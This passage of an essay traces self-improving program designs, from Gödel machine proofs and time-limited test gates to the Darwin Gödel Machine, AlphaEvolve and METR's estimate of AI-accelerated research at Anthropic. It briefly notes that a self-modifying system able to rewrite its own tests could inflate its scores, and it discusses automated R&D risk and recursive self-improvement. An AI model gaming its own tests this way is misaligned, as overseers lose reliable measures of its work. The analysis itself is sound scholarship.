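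As for Rice's and Blum's theorems, Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. He added that people cannot do much about those either. I find this unconvincing, because people often adopt improvements after testing them, without any proof. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" also relied on testing, and undid any self-modification that had not led to faster rewards.

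Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a test based on proofs in a fixed, sound system misses infinitely many improvements. One can list every rewrite that such a test accepts by generating all the proofs. But no procedure can list exactly the true improvements, because some rewrites are improvements only if the old program never gives the right answer, and running the program cannot confirm that it never will. If the test missed only finitely many improvements, one could add them to the list of accepted rewrites and get a list of exactly the true improvements, which is impossible.

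*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a further objection, the "Löbian obstacle", which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had examined in 2013. It arises when each agent in a series may build its successor only after proving that the successor will act well, and the successor relies on proofs in turn. The agent must then prove that the successor's logic is consistent, since an inconsistent logic can prove any action good. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of the usual strength cannot prove its own consistency, so each agent could approve only successors with a weaker logic than its own. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. The machine cannot prove this from those axioms, so the designers have to vouch for it.

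The machine's proofs about the outside world also depend on assumed probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that such proofs are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations. Schmidhuber had replied to a similar question that one can add the standard axioms of probability. Adding them makes the reasoning valid but doesn't make the assumed probabilities correct.

### Testing instead of proving

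Moser and colleagues also studied an alternative, an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. They defined a program as good if it outputs 1 when given 0, and as bad otherwise. If a gate always stopped and accepted exactly the improvements, one could take a bad program p and construct a candidate q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if it rejects q. In the first case the gate has accepted a bad program, and in the second it has rejected an improvement, so no such gate can exist. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs the candidate on which the gate fails.

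A time limit removes the problem. If a program counts as good only when it outputs 1 within, say, a million steps, the gate can run each candidate for a million steps and check whether it does. The candidate q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate, including the million-step test, before giving its answer.

But the gate now measures something slightly different from what its designers want, and repeated updates can widen the gap. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of programs in which each new version answers one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong. For ten tasks, it looks like this:

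| Version | Right within the limit | Right, but too late | Wrong | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and the program ends up half as good as it was. Testing occasionally with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

### What each design takes as given

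| Design | What can change | What makes a change acceptable | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing compiler | Its own speed | It follows rules that preserve meaning | Correct rules, and the function the compiler computes |
| EURISKO | Its heuristics | Results on the task, and Lenat's judgement | The task, the first heuristics and continued help |
| Gödel machine | All of its software | A proof of higher expected utility | The utility function, true and consistent axioms, and the first proof searcher |
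| Gate with a time limit | Whatever someone or something proposes | A higher score within the limit | The tests, the limit and a source of proposals |

The compiler needs the least specified in advance because its rules depend only on the programming language, regardless of a program's purpose or the world it runs in. For the same reason, it can't choose between programs that do different things. The Gödel machine can, and once running, it would rewrite itself without anyone's approval, which is close to the mechanical repetition Turchin wanted. But its designers would first have to specify a correct goal and a correct description of the world.

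## 2013–2026: AI systems that rewrite their own code, compared with program transformers

Instead of relying on its designers for a description of the world, as a Gödel machine must, a program could build one from experience, and Khudobakhshov (2013), in *Metacomputations and Program-Based Knowledge Representation*, applied the Futamura projections to this task. Vitaly Khudobakhshov, of St Petersburg State University, wrote the paper for the 2013 conference on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can deal with problems of every kind. He started with a program pred, which takes a record of experience e and the current state of the world w, and predicts the next state:

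```
model             =  spec(pred, e)       predicts the next state from w
model generator   =  spec(spec, pred)    turns any record e into a model
generator of
model generators  =  spec(spec, spec)    turns any pred into a model generator
```

These are Futamura's equations with a predictor in place of the interpreter, so they have the same limit. The model makes exactly the predictions pred would have made from the same record, only faster. Turchin's plan for a "computer individual" that compiles its knowledge during sleep had the same limit.

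To let the system learn, Khudobakhshov added a program imp, which takes a model, the previous state of the world and the state that followed. If the model predicted that state, imp returns the model unchanged. Otherwise it returns a model that gets this case right. He then asked whether imp could improve itself. Specializing imp to one pair of world states gives a program that turns an old model into a new one, and imp can correct this program from an example, such as the model that a "teacher" system would have produced. But the corrected version is useless once the state of the world changes, and the system has to go back to the original imp. Khudobakhshov concluded that improving imp in general requires another program above it. This follows from his definition, which lets imp correct a program on individual examples but gives it no measure of how good an improver is. The optimizing compiler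 that processes its own text also lacks such a measure.

### Learning as a substitute for specialization

At the following year's conference, Potapov and Rodionov proposed using specialization to make universal induction efficient. Universal induction explains data by searching for programs that could have produced them, which is extremely slow. *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover* (2018) sets out the idea in a general form. Let μ be a program that generates data from a hidden description, and let S(μ, x) search for a description from which μ would generate x. Specializing the search to a particular μ gives

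ν = spec(S, μ), and ν(x) = S(μ, x).

Suppose that μ adds 222 to its input. To find the input that gives 276, S might try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reach 54 at the 55th attempt. A good ν would just subtract 222. Turchin's supercompiler did something similar for binary addition, which was an easy case. If μ draws a picture from a description of a scene, ν has to recognize the scene in the picture, and no known specializer can derive such a program from the text of μ.

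A neural network can learn to recognize pictures from examples. The 2018 paper treats such a recognizer as the result of specializing universal induction, which helps show what the network replaces. But training does not guarantee that the equation holds, and a trained network may be wrong about any particular picture.

The paper also describes a partial version, which keeps the search but uses a neural network to adapt it to one kind of problem. The search is a genetic algorithm, which maintains a collection of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. People normally write the rule for combining them, but here the network learned it.

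Klimov still thought in January 2022 that AI would need metacomputation "to go beyond Neural Networks". He wanted to use it to manipulate models of the world, which he considered the main omission of neural AI, and to control artificial evolution, which people thought was too slow. But neural networks themselves made the evolution of programs practical within about three years, because language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text and code, turned out to be good at proposing changes to programs. The two systems described next rely on language models, and neither contains a supercompiler.

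### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, an extra tool that helps one language model may make another perform worse.

Their system rewrites a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then worked as follows:

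```
archive := the first agent
repeat 80 times:
     choose a parent from the archive, favouring high scores and few children
     the parent studies the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature
     the parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code
     test the new agent on programming tasks
     if it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive
```

An agent can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The best agent on one benchmark descended from two such agents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage.

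The agents improved the program around the language model, which never changed, for instance by adding the ability to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench consists of tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

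| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

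On Polyglot, the gain was 24 percentage points on the tasks that guided the search but only 16.5 on the whole benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores is likely to inflate the gain somewhat. The SWE-bench result also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be somewhat too high. Much of the improvement was real, however, since the agents also did better with other models and on the other benchmark. The best Polyglot agent far surpassed Aider, an agent that people had developed over a year using that benchmark.

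To test whether the agents also became better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent wrote every modification. Its early gains were good but quickly tapered off, and the full system overtook it. This is direct evidence that a later round can benefit from an earlier one, which the optimizing compiler could not achieve. Another version kept no archive, so every change built on the latest agent. It also did worse than the full system, because a bad change made later improvements harder.

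A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues did not know whether a longer run would have kept producing gains, and they expected the fixed language model to limit them. The agents could not change the outer loop, which chose the parents and maintained the archive. Later designs loosen some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and has improved in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task.

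Hyperagents comes closest to removing the limit that Khudobakhshov described, since no separate, fixed program has to do the improving. The tests that decide whether a change is good are different, because a system that could rewrite them could raise its score by making them easier.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves programs its users supply. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve chooses an earlier program from its database and shows it to a language model along with other attempts and their scores. The model proposes specific replacements in the program's text, and AlphaEvolve scores the new program and stores the result in the database. The system used two versions of Google's Gemini, a smaller one that produced many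 ideas quickly and a larger one that contributed occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve's advantage over older genetic programming is that nobody has to write the rules for changing programs. Novikov and colleagues tested how much the other parts contributed on two mathematical problems. Results were worse when the model always started from the original program, and when the prompt left out background on the problem. Using only a small model also made results worse on the one problem where they tried it.

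AlphaEvolve also changed code used to make its successors. Training Gemini requires an enormous number of matrix multiplications, and a program called a kernel divides each one into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The experiments took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed.

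Judging by these two percentages, one such improvement can feed back only a little. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by about 19 per cent. For that to save 1 per cent of training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of it, which is the most that even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved. The saving improves the next Gemini only if Google uses the time for more training or experiments. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the gains took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

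A year later AlphaEvolve was in regular use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helps design Google's next AI chips and that in two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage that software needs by nearly 9 per cent. Outside Google, *CodeEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source system of the same type, which matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

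### The two kinds of system compared

Zhang and colleagues relate their system to the Gödel machine. Novikov and colleagues relate theirs to superoptimization, the search for the fastest program equivalent to a given one, which dates from the 1980s. Neither group makes the comparison with program transformers below.

| | Supercompilers and partial evaluators | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve |
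|---|---|---|---|
| Is meaning preserved? | Yes, wherever the original gives a result | No, the agent is supposed to behave differently | Only if the task requires it |
| What justifies a change? | Rules proved correct for every input | Scores on programming tasks | The user's scoring function, sometimes with a proof |
| Who sets the standard? | The definition of the programming language | The researchers and the benchmark's authors | The user |
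| Where do new ideas come from? | People, who write the rules and strategies | A language model | A language model |
| Does a second round gain? | Usually little or nothing | Yes, within runs of 80 rounds | Yes within a run, and slowly through Gemini |

A supercompiler applied to its own output has only the rules it had before, and applying them again usually brings no further improvement. A language model can try a different idea in each round, and the scores from earlier rounds give it new information about what works. Burstall and Darlington's method relied on a person for the "eureka" ideas, which the model now supplies. Its ideas draw on the human code and text in its training data, so these systems do not show what a program could achieve from its own text alone.

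AI systems that rewrite their own code this freely lose the guarantee of equivalence that program transformers provide. A change can pass every test in a benchmark and still break something the tests don't cover.

### A model proposes and a checker decides

AlphaEvolve shows that the two approaches can work together. Some of its tasks required the new program to do the same job as the old one, and Novikov and colleagues ensured this in several ways:

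| Task | Gain | Why the result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | The new rule only ranks machines already able to run the job |
| Dividing matrices into blocks | 23% faster kernel | The mathematical operation stays the same |
| An arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Fewer bits in the circuit | It had to pass verification, and the chip's designers confirmed it |
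| Multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Exact algebra |
| FlashAttention, a program used in running language models | 32% faster | Tests on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts |

For the first two tasks, people limited changes to a part where a bad proposal could only waste time. This closely resembles Turchin's division of the supercompiler into a trusted core and a fallible strategy, with the language model in place of the strategy.

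Matrix multiplication requires more of the checker, because the model can change the algorithm itself. A smaller example shows why a complete check is possible. Multiplying the complex numbers a + bi and c + di normally takes four multiplications: ac, bd, ad and bc. The real part of the answer is ac − bd and the imaginary part is ad + bc. One can save a multiplication by computing (a + b)(c + d) in place of the last two:

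```
(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd  =  ac + ad + bc + bd − ac − bd
                          =  ad + bc
```

The calculation proves that the two methods agree for all numbers. The check for 4 × 4 matrices is the same in principle. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 256 possible products of an entry from the first and an entry from the second. The checker has to confirm how often each product occurs in each of the 16 entries of the answer, which means comparing 4,096 numbers. AlphaEvolve rounded the coefficients of its method to whole or half numbers so that the comparison could be exact.

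These methods are fixed lists of additions and multiplications without loops, so Rice's theorem, which concerns programs in general, does not prevent a checker from verifying them. For wider classes of programs, a checker has to reject some correct proposals because it cannot prove them correct.

The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds on large matrices, which the method treats as 4 × 4 matrices whose entries are smaller matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the method is applied at five levels, reducing the number of multiplications from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or by almost 10 per cent. The saving continues to grow with size, whereas positive supercompilation can speed up a program only by a constant factor. Theorists already knew of methods that need even fewer multiplications for extremely large matrices.

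The circuit is weaker evidence for the value of the language model. AlphaEvolve found that some bits were unnecessary, but the ordinary tools that turn a circuit description into hardware independently found the same simplification, so fixed rules may be enough for improvements of this kind.

Random tests, like those in the first stage for FlashAttention, are much weaker than a proof. If a change causes an error for one input in 2³² (about 4.3 billion), a million random tests have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it. Confirmation by experts therefore mattered, but it meant that people had to do work that a supercompiler's core does automatically.

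Program transformers could use the same division of labour. A language model could suggest the lemmas that Klyuchnikov and Romanenko's higher-level supercompiler found by crude search. The lower supercompiler would still check each one, so a bad suggestion would waste time but could not make the resulting program wrong. Klimov considered the most important obstacle to be that users cannot tell the machine what they want from a transformation. A model might help with this too, by letting them describe it in ordinary language.

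### AI in the development of AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine left its language model unchanged, and AlphaEvolve affected Gemini only slightly. Companies that develop language models also use them throughout their research, which could have a much larger effect. In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR published a study of this at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

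METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

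METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. He also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. AlphaEvolve has the same bias because it needs a function that can score every attempt.

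Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

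Anthropic's earlier estimates had been lower or less well supported. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2.

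Anthropic has also set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

In this process, a better model helps people build the next model sooner, so a later round gains from an earlier one. But the loop also includes Anthropic's researchers, computers and data, and the researchers decide what counts as a better model. The new model also comes from training, whereas a program transformer would derive it from the text of the old one.

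Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But the published estimate compares only two periods, so a one-time doubling of the rate would fit it about as well as continuing acceleration. Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions differ on what happens after such a doubling.
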